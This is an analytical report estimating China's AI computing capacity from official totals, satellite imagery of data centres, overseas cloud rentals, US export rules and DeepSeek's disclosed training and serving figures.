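The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) relays a ministry total of 90 EFLOPS for the end of 2024, while *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025) reports a ministry total of 788 EFLOPS by June 2025. Most of this apparent ninefold growth probably came from a new way of counting, since Gu also reports that the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur estimated 725 EFLOPS for 2024. The ministry may have changed the numerical precision at which it measures computing power.

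The totals have been consistent enough to compare since June 2025. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) gives the total for March 2026, and the National Bureau of Statistics' *赋能千行百业 开启未来新篇* gives the one for June. The latest total is 2,592 EFLOPS for September 2026, from Zhou and Zhao's *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (2026). They report growth of 146% in a year, which implies about 1,054 EFLOPS in September 2025.

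| End of | EFLOPS | H100e | Added in the quarter, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million | |
| September 2025 | 1,054 | 1.07 million | 270,000 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million | 540,000 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1.90 million | 300,000 |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million | 310,000 |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.62 million | 410,000 |

An additional 300,000 H200s would roughly double a typical quarter's growth in the official total, so they should be visible if officials counted them promptly. Growth in the last quarter of 2025 was twice that of the quarter before, but smuggling alone is unlikely to explain it, because that quarter's growth exceeded Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing power smuggled into China that year. Huawei may have delivered many chips, or local officials may have reported more centres at the end of the year.

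Subtracting domestic output from the official total leaves too much uncertainty to identify a sudden inflow. The total grew by about 1 million H100e in the first nine months of 2026. If Chinese makers supplied 600,000 of that, about 400,000 came from elsewhere, compared with only 100,000 if they supplied 900,000. The 300,000 gap between these estimates is as large as the whole inflow an observer would be looking for, and it depends mostly on Huawei's output.

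Better monitoring can also be mistaken for new capacity. *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (Gao, 2025) reports that a national platform could monitor 857,000 petaflops at the end of December 2025. CGTN (2026) reported that the platform had connected 1.37 million by the end of March. The monitored amount rose by 513,000 petaflops while the national total rose by only 292,000, so the platform must have been connecting centres that already existed. Anyone who mistook the platform's figure for China's total would have inferred an increase of 520,000 H100e in three months.

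Provincial totals offer a rough check. China Daily (2026) reports that Guizhou's computing power nearly tripled in 2025 to over 150 EFLOPS, and that the province invested over 22 billion yuan (about $3.1 billion) in computing facilities. If the EFLOPS figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, Guizhou added about 100,000 H100e at $31,000 each. That is close to the price of an H100 in a complete server, so the claim is at least financially plausible.

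Adding up provincial totals could count some machines twice. The Chongqing municipal government's *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026) sets a target for the city to be able to dispatch 100,000 petaflops of AI computing by 2027, and supports a Chongqing computing base in Xinjiang, over 2,000 km away. Officials in both places have a reason to count that base. The national announcements don't explain how officials remove such duplicates.

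The totals also include little-used centres. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) found that the use of AI computing centres varied widely, and singled out those led by local governments and state-owned investors as needing improvement. Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, said in June 2026 that the company had never had quite enough computing power. A government centre with old chips or slow links may be of little use to Tencent for training a large model, but its chips still count towards the 2,592 EFLOPS.

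## What can be seen of data centres in China and abroad

China's official totals don't list individual data centres, but large ones are hard to hide. Thousands of AI chips in one place need a lot of electricity and cooling, and much of the equipment for both stands outdoors, where commercial satellites can photograph it. Analysts use the images to estimate how much power a site can draw, and then how many chips that power could run.

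### From buildings to megawatts

Epoch AI marks the buildings, substations, on-site power plants, backup power and cooling equipment on its satellite images of data centres. A substation limits how much electricity can reach the site, but operators may build it to allow for later expansion. Backup generators suggest how much equipment the operator wants to keep running in a power cut. Cooling equipment is the best guide to how much power the servers use, because nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat. An analyst identifies the type and size of each cooling unit, estimates how much heat it can remove, and adds up the estimates.

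Documents help to date a data centre's construction and identify its owner. Epoch AI uses permits as well as images for its worldwide database. In China it also relies on company disclosures and local government announcements.

### From megawatts to chips

The conversion from a site's electricity supply to a number of chips takes three steps:

1. Divide the supply by the site's overhead ratio, known as power usage effectiveness. At a ratio of 1.25, each 100 MW used by the servers and network requires another 25 MW for cooling and other equipment.
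2. Multiply by the share of the racks that are in use.
3. Divide by the power per chip, including the chip's share of the server's other parts.

Nvidia's server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kW, or about 1.3 kW per chip. A site with a 100 MW supply, an overhead ratio of 1.25 and three-quarters of its racks in use could therefore run about 47,000 H100s, or about 39,000 if the overhead ratio were 1.5.

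The calculation is more reliable when the owner publishes its power use and the chip type is known. OpenAI disclosed the total power capacity of its data centres, and Epoch AI converted it to about 1.7 million H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* bases the power per chip on common server designs, weighted by the mix of chips Nvidia sold each year. For a Chinese site, analysts usually have to estimate the power from images and infer the chips from other evidence.

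In the other direction, 300,000 H200s would need about 380 MW for their servers alone.

### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) is the most detailed public study of a Chinese site. Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Huawei's documents describe servers designed mainly for training and running large models.

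Cottier and Bye bought high-resolution satellite images and compared the roofs. The North zone had few cooling towers. AI servers can use more than ten times as much power in the same space as ordinary ones, so they concluded that the North zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. An estimate based on floor area would have missed this. In the other two zones, four buildings that looked complete had dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 MW of servers.

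Some images also showed signs that the buildings were running. One appeared to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, coloured ghosts around the fans meant that the blades were turning. Three of the four buildings were judged to be in operation, and the last was expected to start by December 2026.

The directory entry, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), gives the sequence:

| Image date | Finding | H100e in operation |
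|---|---|---|
| June 11, 2025 | First building running | 19,000 |
| March 5, 2026 | Crane still over the second | 19,000 |
| May 12, 2026 | Second building running | 41,000 |
| August 18, 2026 | Third building running | 81,000 |

Cooling capacity shows how much equipment a building could hold, so Epoch AI multiplied that capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the wider Horinger area. This lowers the estimate from 286 MW to about 217 MW, of which 170 MW is in the three running buildings. But the 76% may include ordinary data centres, so the AI buildings could be fuller. If Huawei had filled them completely, the total would rise from 81,000 to about 107,000 H100e.

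No image shows the chips, so Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei installed its own chips about four months after they were sold, and worked out the mix from estimates of Huawei's sales. They estimated that the site has 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, which Huawei's disclosures suggest are worth about 0.76 H100e each, and 8,000 older 910Bs, for a total of 81,000 H100e (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000). As a check, they calculated that Horinger would have used about 11% of all 910Cs sold, which is plausible for one of Huawei's largest sites.

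Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Even at the top of the uncertainty interval, it would have only about 12%. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, when a building designed for Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips should open.

Horinger may not be China's largest AI site, because Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that another campus in Inner Mongolia holds the equivalent of 123,000 H100s. It also assumes that the chips there are 910Cs, and only speculates that ByteDance owns and uses them.

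These studies also help in judging announcements. Tom's Hardware relays an unnamed source's claim that Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, has a one-gigawatt data centre. The source didn't name the chip supplier, but Z.ai has recently trained on Huawei chips. Horinger's figures imply about 1.5 kW per chip, so with the same overhead ratio of 1.25, a gigawatt would run about 530,000 910Cs. That is nearly 60% of the 910Cs Huawei had sold by March 2026. Unless Z.ai has a large supply of newer chips, a gigawatt is probably what the site could eventually use.

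DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a site in Inner Mongolia to run its models for users, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by TechNode (2026). Epoch AI's projection for Horinger implies about 0.49 H100e per 950DT, so these chips would provide about 78,000 H100e, nearly as much as Horinger has now. The schedule depends on how fast Huawei can make the chips.

### What a building can hide

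The assumption about chip type matters most for detecting an inflow. Suppose that Horinger's three running buildings held smuggled Nvidia chips. From above they would look the same, but their computing power would be very different:

| Chips in 170 MW | Power per chip | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei 910B and 910C | 1.5 kW | 113,000 | 81,000 |
| H200 | 1.3 kW | 133,000 | 133,000 |
| B200 | 1.8 kW | 95,000 | 238,000 |

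The figures in the Nvidia rows are slightly too high because they leave out power for networking between servers. Even so, B200s would give the site almost three times its estimated computing power, well above the top of the 90% interval. That interval is useful only if Huawei used its own chips. This is a safe assumption at a Huawei site but much less safe at one rented by ByteDance.

New chips can also be installed without any change to the building. If 24% of Horinger's racks are empty, their share of the cooling could support another 42,000 H200s. An owner can also replace old servers. Satellite images are therefore more useful for detecting new data centres than new chips.

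Small sites are harder to find. A 10 MW site could hold about 5,600 B200s, or 14,000 H100e, perhaps on a few floors of an ordinary data centre. About 38 sites of that size could hold 300,000 H200s. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracks more than 1,000 data centres in China with a combined capacity of over 24 GW, so the chips would take up less than 2% of that capacity. Spreading the chips out would slow the training of a large model, because chips at different sites exchange results more slowly. It would affect the running of finished models much less, since each site can answer its own users.

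A single hidden site could be larger if it were built beside a plant that already uses a lot of power. An aluminium smelter can draw several hundred megawatts, so a data centre next to one might not need a conspicuous new power line. Its cooling equipment would also be harder to recognise among industrial buildings, and an analyst would have to think to look there. Cottier and Bye searched China's major data-centre hubs. A search of that kind could easily miss a site elsewhere with 50,000 H200s, which would need about 64 MW, less than the third Horinger building uses. Government agencies with classified imagery may do better.

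Public lists of clusters are therefore lower bounds. China has 15% of the computing performance in the dataset from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and the United States has 75%. Epoch AI's cluster data cover an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's total, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI*, a news brief on a June 2026 update. If researchers find a smaller fraction of Chinese clusters than of American ones, China's real share is higher than its share of the list.

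China's own figures suggest that most of its computing power is outside the best-known sites. Horinger and Bayin Ulanqab together have about 204,000 H100e, 8% of the 2.62 million implied by the official total for September 2026. The size of the whole industry is also uncertain, as Everlyn and colleagues report that published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15.

### Chips that never enter China

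A Chinese developer can also use chips in another country. The best-known example is in Johor, Malaysia, where the American cloud company Oracle has a cluster for ByteDance. Engineers in China can send it instructions and receive a trained model over the internet, while the chips stay in Malaysia.

If Oracle added 100,000 B200s abroad, neither Nvidia's accounts nor customs records would link them to China. Satellite images could show a new building, and its size might give a good estimate of the number of chips inside. But the number available to Chinese developers would depend on who rented the chips, and outsiders would have to learn who the renters were from a loan document, a company statement or a leak.

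Some contracts become public. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s at a Japanese cloud provider. Those chips are equivalent to 37,500 H100e, almost half of what Horinger has. The price was $80,000 a chip, about twice the purchase price, presumably because it also covers electricity, buildings and several years of service. Carnegie adds that Chinese customers have reserved much of South-East Asia's new computing capacity in contracts of five to seven years, and that such deals were legal under American law at the time.

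### Estimates of remote access

ChinaTalk's median estimate is that Chinese users have access to the equivalent of 1,026,000 H100 chips abroad, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk assigned a range to each known cluster, including those of Tencent and Alibaba in South-East Asia, and used tender documents and press reports for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. It then scaled the result up to allow for undiscovered rentals and ran a Monte Carlo simulation like the one it used for smuggled chips. The largest source of uncertainty is the Johor cluster.

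The multiplier is hard to check. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what percentage of their computing served firms headquartered in China, and none gave a figure. ChinaTalk considers smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips the least understood part of the market.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated a lower and an upper bound instead. The lower bound, 670,000 H100e, comes from reported rentals. The upper bound is what would remain for Chinese customers if they rented every available chip:

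- American companies had sold about 20 million H100e of AI chips from 2022 through 2025.
- About 16 million remain after subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't rent out computing.
- About 11 million remain after subtracting the chips that American AI developers use.
- King then examined a leftover category of smaller buyers and reached about 9 million.

The two bounds differ by a factor of 13. King doesn't think the upper one is realistic, and expects the true figure to be near 670,000 if the press reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's median is about 50% higher, and its allowance for undiscovered rentals could explain much of the difference. King's and ChinaTalk's estimates probably share many press reports, so their rough agreement only modestly supports either.

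How much renting 670,000 H100e abroad would add to China's computing power depends on how much it has at home. King says renting could raise the total by over 60%, which implies that China has less than 1.1 million H100e at home. ChinaTalk estimates that it has about 1.8 million, in which case renting would add 37%.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use the overseas chips for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel. That seems mistaken when the whole run is in one data centre, because the chips exchange results only with other chips nearby. Carnegie reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in South-East Asia. Rules on sending Chinese users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle than signal delay.

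Remote access could also grow faster than physical imports. In October 2026, IFP estimated that it would rise from 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (Avdeev, 2026), a Russian article based on a South China Morning Post report. That increase averages 450,000 H100e a quarter, more than an inflow of 300,000 H200s, and none of it would appear in Chinese customs data. The United States restricted such rentals in November, after IFP made its projection.

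### The American rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires sellers and data centres to investigate whether their customers have Chinese owners. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a social media user sees. ByteDance runs some of the largest of these, so an observer who finds ByteDance renting a cluster can't tell from that alone whether the rental needs a licence.

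Morrison Foerster explains that the rule's limit on computing power applies across data centres that work together as one, so a provider can't avoid it by splitting a cluster among linked buildings. The licence requirement also covers chips already abroad if their owner transfers them or begins to use them for Chinese customers above the limit. Providers that served such customers before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The government is accepting comments until January 19 and could still change the rule.

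Satellites will do little to help enforce the limit, because it equals about 760 H100s, which need only about 1 MW. The smallest AI building at Horinger uses 42 MW. Officials will have to rely on contracts, ownership records and the providers' own checks. Sellers must report some exports to American-owned data centres in the five countries with new licence requirements, but those reports go to the government.

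Rental prices may give outsiders an early sign of how well the rule is working. *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reported six days after the rule took effect that Asian data centres were offering their capacity to American customers. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) says that Chinese firms dominate the region's rental market, so one would expect rents to fall if they were leaving. If rents recovered without new customers from elsewhere, Chinese firms might have returned through companies that conceal their ownership. Owners who can't find new tenants may also sell their servers, some of which could reach China through brokers already operating in Malaysia and Singapore.

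## What released models reveal about their developers' compute

A model that a Chinese company trains on rented chips in Malaysia never appears in customs records, but the company still has to release it if it wants customers. DeepSeek and several of its Chinese rivals publish their models' parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, often with a technical report on the training. They also sell access to the models, so anyone can see the price and measure the speed. Analysts use this information to estimate how much computing a model took to train and how much it takes to run. These estimates don't give the number of chips the developer has, and both amounts can change a great deal without any new chips.

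### Two ways to estimate training compute

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two approaches. One uses the size of the model and the amount of data:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

A token is a unit of text, usually a word or part of one. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. In training, working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Only active parameters, the ones used to process a given token, count. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks.

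The other approach uses the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation.

Utilisation here means the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of models, puts it at 30% to 50% for large runs. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because developers often don't disclose their utilisation.

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a useful historical example because DeepSeek disclosed enough for both methods. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

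6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (FLOP).

Using all 671 billion parameters would have made the answer 18 times too high.

DeepSeek also reported 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800. That chip has the same 16-bit peak as the H100, 989 trillion operations per second. At full speed, the chips would have performed

(2.788 × 10⁶) × 3,600 × (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The model needed 3.3 × 10²⁴, so utilisation was about 33%. This is within the normal range, which makes the reported hours believable.

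The normal range of utilisation also limits how many final-run hours DeepSeek could have left out. ChinaTalk multiplies the reported figure by 1.5 to allow for likely underreporting. If all the extra hours belonged to the final run, utilisation would have been 22%. At 30%, the bottom of the normal range, the run would have taken 3.1 million hours, 10% more than DeepSeek reported. A larger omission would more likely be in work outside the final run.

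The estimate also depends on which peak speed the analyst uses. DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the H800's peak is twice as high, and utilisation against that peak was 17%. An analyst who didn't know the reported figure and assumed 40% of the 8-bit peak would have inferred about 1.2 million GPU-hours, less than half the actual report.

DeepSeek's report on its 2026 models, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the figures needed to count their operations. The last column below assumes 33% utilisation.

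| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute, FLOP | H800s needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1,300 |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3,800 |

The release of V4-Pro is not evidence of an inflow, because a developer with a few thousand old H800s could have trained it. A 90-day training run at 30% to 50% utilisation would need between 2,500 and 4,200 H800s. An H200 has the same peak speed, so 300,000 H200s would be enough for more than 70 such runs at once.

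A much larger model would be better evidence. If one developer used all 300,000 H200s in a single 90-day run at 33% utilisation, the run would use 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly 80 times V4-Pro's training compute. A Chinese model trained with that much compute would be strong evidence of an enormous cluster, but the cluster could be outside China.

The number of operations doesn't identify the chip either. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, put the peak of Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 752 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At the same utilisation, about 5,000 of them could replace the 3,800 H800s. Blablová and Rahman also say that utilisation in large clusters of Huawei chips has historically been poor, so the real number would probably be higher.

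### Computing outside the final run

DeepSeek's total for V3 excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which developers change or remove one part of a design to see what difference it makes. Counting operations also leaves out work that developers have to repeat. V3's training went smoothly, and DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier saved version. For V4, DeepSeek describes sudden spikes in the model's error and says that going back to an earlier version helped only temporarily. Each time DeepSeek went back, the chips repeated arithmetic that the formula counts once.

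The formula also leaves out most post-training, the work that turns a model trained on general text into a useful assistant. DeepSeek reported only 5,000 chip-hours of post-training for V3, or 0.2% of the total. But V3 learned some of its reasoning from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 models, and the total excludes R1's training.

V4's post-training was more elaborate. DeepSeek first trained separate expert models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, then trained one model to imitate them all. The experts learned partly by reinforcement learning, which uses chips to generate many attempts at problems, then trains the model to make the successful approaches more likely.

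Generating text takes more chip time than you would expect from the amount of arithmetic. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that a server with eight H800s produced about 14,800 tokens a second when running V3 and R1, a figure repeated in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. Generating a trillion tokens at that speed would take 150,000 chip-hours. Training V3 on a trillion tokens took 180,000, although training requires three times as much arithmetic per token. Generation is less efficient because memory bandwidth limits its speed.

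A developer that generated 14.8 trillion tokens of practice attempts and synthetic data in this way would use 2.2 million chip-hours, almost as many as V3's whole final training run. If Chinese developers used an inflow of chips mainly for this kind of work, their models could improve while estimates of their training compute stayed the same.

### Estimating from benchmark scores

Some developers disclose neither the size of a model nor the hardware. Analysts can then estimate training compute from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. Epoch AI's procedure has five steps:

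1. Collect benchmark scores for many models whose training compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve that relates the score to training compute.
3. Find the new model's score on the curve and read off the compute.
4. Repeat this for other benchmarks, and check whether the answer holds up when some scores are left out.
5. Combine the result with anything known about the developer's chips.

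Estimates of training compute are rough. Epoch AI's database has three confidence levels, whose 90% intervals extend from the estimate by a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in each direction. If a model's training compute is estimated at 10²⁵ FLOP, within a factor of 10, a 90-day run could have used anywhere from 400 to 40,000 H800s.

Better methods can make such an estimate wrong, as V4-Flash shows. DeepSeek trained it with 24% less compute than V3, but in DeepSeek's own tests, its base model beats the base model of V3.2, a later version of V3, on most benchmarks. An analyst who fitted curves to the V3 family would have concluded that V4-Flash took more compute than V3. Epoch AI suggests comparing only models with similar algorithmic efficiency. But analysts can't measure a new model's efficiency without knowing its compute, so they have to guess which older models are similar.

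A model can also score higher by reasoning for longer. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash performs comparably to V4-Pro on reasoning tests when given more time to think, even though its training took only about a quarter as much compute. The extra compute is used when someone runs the model, so anyone relying on a curve fitted to training compute would wrongly attribute it to training.

Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, causes a similar error. The student can acquire abilities that took far more computing to develop in the teacher. If the teacher belongs to another company, that computing is not evidence that the student's developer has chips.

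Analysts also cannot use these estimates to show that more compute made Chinese models better, because the estimates are derived from the models' benchmark scores. Epoch AI recommends excluding them from any study of how compute affects benchmark scores.

### From tokens served to chips

A developer also needs chips to run its models for customers. If analysts know how many tokens it processes and how fast each chip processes them, they can estimate how many chips it uses for this. DeepSeek published both figures for the 24 hours from noon on February 27, 2025. Its V3 and R1 models took in 608 billion tokens and produced 168 billion.

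Each server with eight H800s could take in about 73,700 tokens a second or produce about 14,800. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so:

- 608 billion ÷ 86,400 ÷ 73,700 ≈ 95 servers for input
- 168 billion ÷ 86,400 ÷ 14,800 ≈ 131 servers for output

The total is about 227 servers, or 1,800 H800s. DeepSeek reported an average of 226.75 servers and a peak of 278, according to Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%*. The agreement is expected because the speeds were averages for the same fleet, but it shows that the published figures are consistent.

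Outside engineers have also checked DeepSeek's reported speeds. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that 96 H100s processed 52,300 input tokens and generated 22,300 output tokens a second per eight-chip server, and that this nearly matched DeepSeek's throughput. So DeepSeek's fleet could plausibly have handled the traffic the company reported.

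The disclosure covers only the chips that were serving users. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek moved chips from serving to research and training at night, when demand was lower. Adding the 2,224 chips in use at the peak to the 2,048 that trained V3 could therefore count some chips twice, and it would leave out chips used only for research. Outside estimates of DeepSeek's whole fleet vary widely.

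Most developers don't publish their serving speeds, and estimates based on a general conversion factor can be far off. ChinaTalk assumes 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour when it converts business use of AI into chips. For DeepSeek's 776 billion tokens, that factor would imply about 40,000 H100e, 22 times the actual average. ChinaTalk applies it to many companies' models, some of which are presumably much less efficient to run than DeepSeek's.

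Even for a single model, speed varies with the set-up. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives 982 tokens a second per chip when each user receives 50 tokens a second, while its *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* gives 74 at the same user speed. The H200 has more memory than the H100, and the tests also used different software and settings. An observer who didn't know about these differences could misjudge the number of chips by a factor of 13.

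Caching has made token counts harder to interpret. When a user sends text that the model has already processed, the server can reuse stored results instead of repeating the work. In February 2025, 56% of DeepSeek's input was cached. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports a share of 97.2% for a newer model, V4.1 Flash, running on Huawei's Ascend 950DT. Each chip could take in about 930,000 tokens a second but had to process only 26,000 of them from scratch.

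This greatly affects estimates of DeepSeek's current fleet. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Harness Releases DAU Data for First Time, Topping 1.5 Million* reports that users of Harness, DeepSeek's software for building AI agents, consumed about 92 trillion tokens a day in early November 2026. That is 119 times the company's total traffic on the day in 2025. If the number of chips had grown in proportion, Harness alone would need about 215,000 H800s.

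The Ascend figures imply far fewer chips. Each Harness user uses about 60 million tokens a day, presumably because an agent resends its long history at every step, and most of that history would be cached. If 99% of the tokens were input, about 1,100 Ascend chips running V4.1 Flash at full load could process them. If each chip produced output as fast as an H800 did in 2025, another 5,800 could generate the remaining 1%. The total is about 7,000 chips, a thirtieth of the other estimate. DeepSeek would need more for busy hours and larger models, but the token count alone is clearly not enough to estimate the number of chips.

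Growth in users is no better a guide to an inflow of chips. Harness's daily users rose almost sixfold in five weeks, from 271,000 in the last week of September to 1.54 million, but nobody has suggested that DeepSeek's chip fleet grew that much.

### Prices, speed and limits

A developer that runs short of chips can ration them by raising the price, making users wait in a queue, or setting a rate limit, which caps how many requests a customer may send in a given time. It can also serve more people at once on each chip, which slows everyone's answers. Outsiders can observe all of these, but they need to watch them together, because a queue that disappears may only mean that answers have become slower.

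DeepSeek has linked its prices to chip supply. When it launched V4 in April 2026, it said V4-Pro would cost up to 12 times as much as V4-Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut on flagship V4‑Pro*. It expected the price to fall sharply once Huawei shipped large numbers of Ascend 950 supernodes (systems that link many chips closely together) in the second half of the year. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that DeepSeek also expected limited throughput until then.

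The price fell earlier than that, in May, when DeepSeek made a 75% promotional discount permanent and so lowered the top rate from 24 yuan to 6 yuan per million tokens. Digital Pakistan, citing Reuters, notes that DeepSeek did not confirm whether a better supply of Ascend chips had made this possible. Either some of the chips came early, or DeepSeek found it could afford the lower price without them.

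DeepSeek may well have had room to cut its prices. On the day it described in 2025, renting its serving chips at $2 an hour each would have cost about $87,000. If every user had paid R1's prices, revenue would have been about $562,000, and DeepSeek could have cut those prices by 84% and still covered the rent. However, many users paid nothing. Large margins still seem possible. DeepSeek puts revenue from each Ascend chip at about 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices, while the servers that Northwestern Polytechnical University rented in January 2026 cost about 11 yuan an hour per H200.

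Software improvements can also quickly reduce the hardware needed to serve a model. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) covers tests of V4 on Nvidia, AMD and Huawei hardware and reports a 100-fold performance improvement in 26 days. Gains that large are probably possible only when the initial software works badly, but even a twofold gain would have the same effect as doubling the number of chips.

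### What an inflow would change

After a large inflow, developers might train larger models. Observers should look at active parameters and training tokens, because a model's advertised size can rise much faster than its training compute. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 2.4 times as many total parameters as V3 but only 1.3 times as many active ones. Training compute could also rise without an inflow, through a longer run, chips rented abroad or chips from Huawei's factories. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to train its next main model, V5, on Ascend 950 chips in 2027. Even if V5 is ten times the size of V4-Pro, its size would not by itself suggest that DeepSeek had imported chips.

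New chips could also speed up releases, since developers could run more experiments at once. But a developer can release a new version by repeating only the post-training of an existing model, and AI coding tools may shorten the work between versions. The time between models trained from scratch would be a better measure than the time between versions.

The price of using a model should fall if chips become more plentiful, but it could also fall because of better software, more caching or competition. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they have good reason to cut prices to win customers. When a model's parameters are public, companies outside China can run it too, which helps observers separate some of these causes. If those companies and the Chinese developer all cut their prices for the model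 at about the same time, better software is the likely explanation. If only the Chinese developer does, it may have more chips or be accepting a smaller profit.

A developer with new chips might also lift its rate limits or offer its strongest model to more customers. If DeepSeek did so, Huawei's chips would now be an obvious alternative explanation to imported ones. On December 1, 2026, DeepSeek published the software it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) reports that Ascend chips already handle large-scale traffic for the model.

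Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, but DeepSeek needs only a fraction of that output. Serving users on Huawei chips also frees DeepSeek's Nvidia chips for training, so a larger supply of Huawei chips could lead to better models even if DeepSeek still did all its training on Nvidia hardware. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs" and expect it to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2027 or 2028. Greater reliance on Huawei would make DeepSeek's models weaker evidence of chip imports.

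Published software can be more specific evidence of which chips a developer uses. Chu reports that the same DeepSeek software also supports Nvidia's SM100 processors, the design used in the B200. A company that tunes its own serving software for the B200 probably has access to B200s, which could be smuggled chips in China or rented chips abroad. Alternatively, DeepSeek may have added the support for developers in other countries who run its models.

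## Who gains from understating or overstating compute

Much of the evidence about China's compute comes from people with a stake in the answer. Developers decide what to disclose about their training runs, officials choose what to tell reporters, and Nvidia decides how to describe its sales to the press. Most of them could gain from an error in either direction:

| Party | Why it might understate China's compute | Why it might overstate it |
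|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI developers | To hide restricted chips or look efficient | To impress investors, customers and recruits |
| Local governments | | To win subsidies and investment |
| Chinese chip makers | To hide restricted suppliers | To win orders and state support |
| Beijing | To look needy when bargaining | To look self-sufficient |
| Nvidia | To make smuggling look minor | To argue that controls only help Huawei |
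| American AI developers | To reassure investors about their lead | To explain a rival's success, or win support for controls |
| Supporters of controls | To show that controls work | To show that enforcement is too weak |
| Opponents of controls | To show that good models need few chips | To show that China gets chips anyway |

Knowing what a speaker wanted at the time, and whether their earlier statements proved accurate, helps an analyst judge whether a claim about compute is likely to be too high or too low. The speaker's identity alone isn't enough to tell.

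### Chinese companies and governments

DeepSeek emphasises in its technical papers how few chips it needed, but in job advertisements it boasted of access to tens of thousands of GPUs with no limits on use, according to *DeepSeek Debates*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025). Both claims could be true, since the papers describe single training runs and the advertisements describe everything an employee might use.

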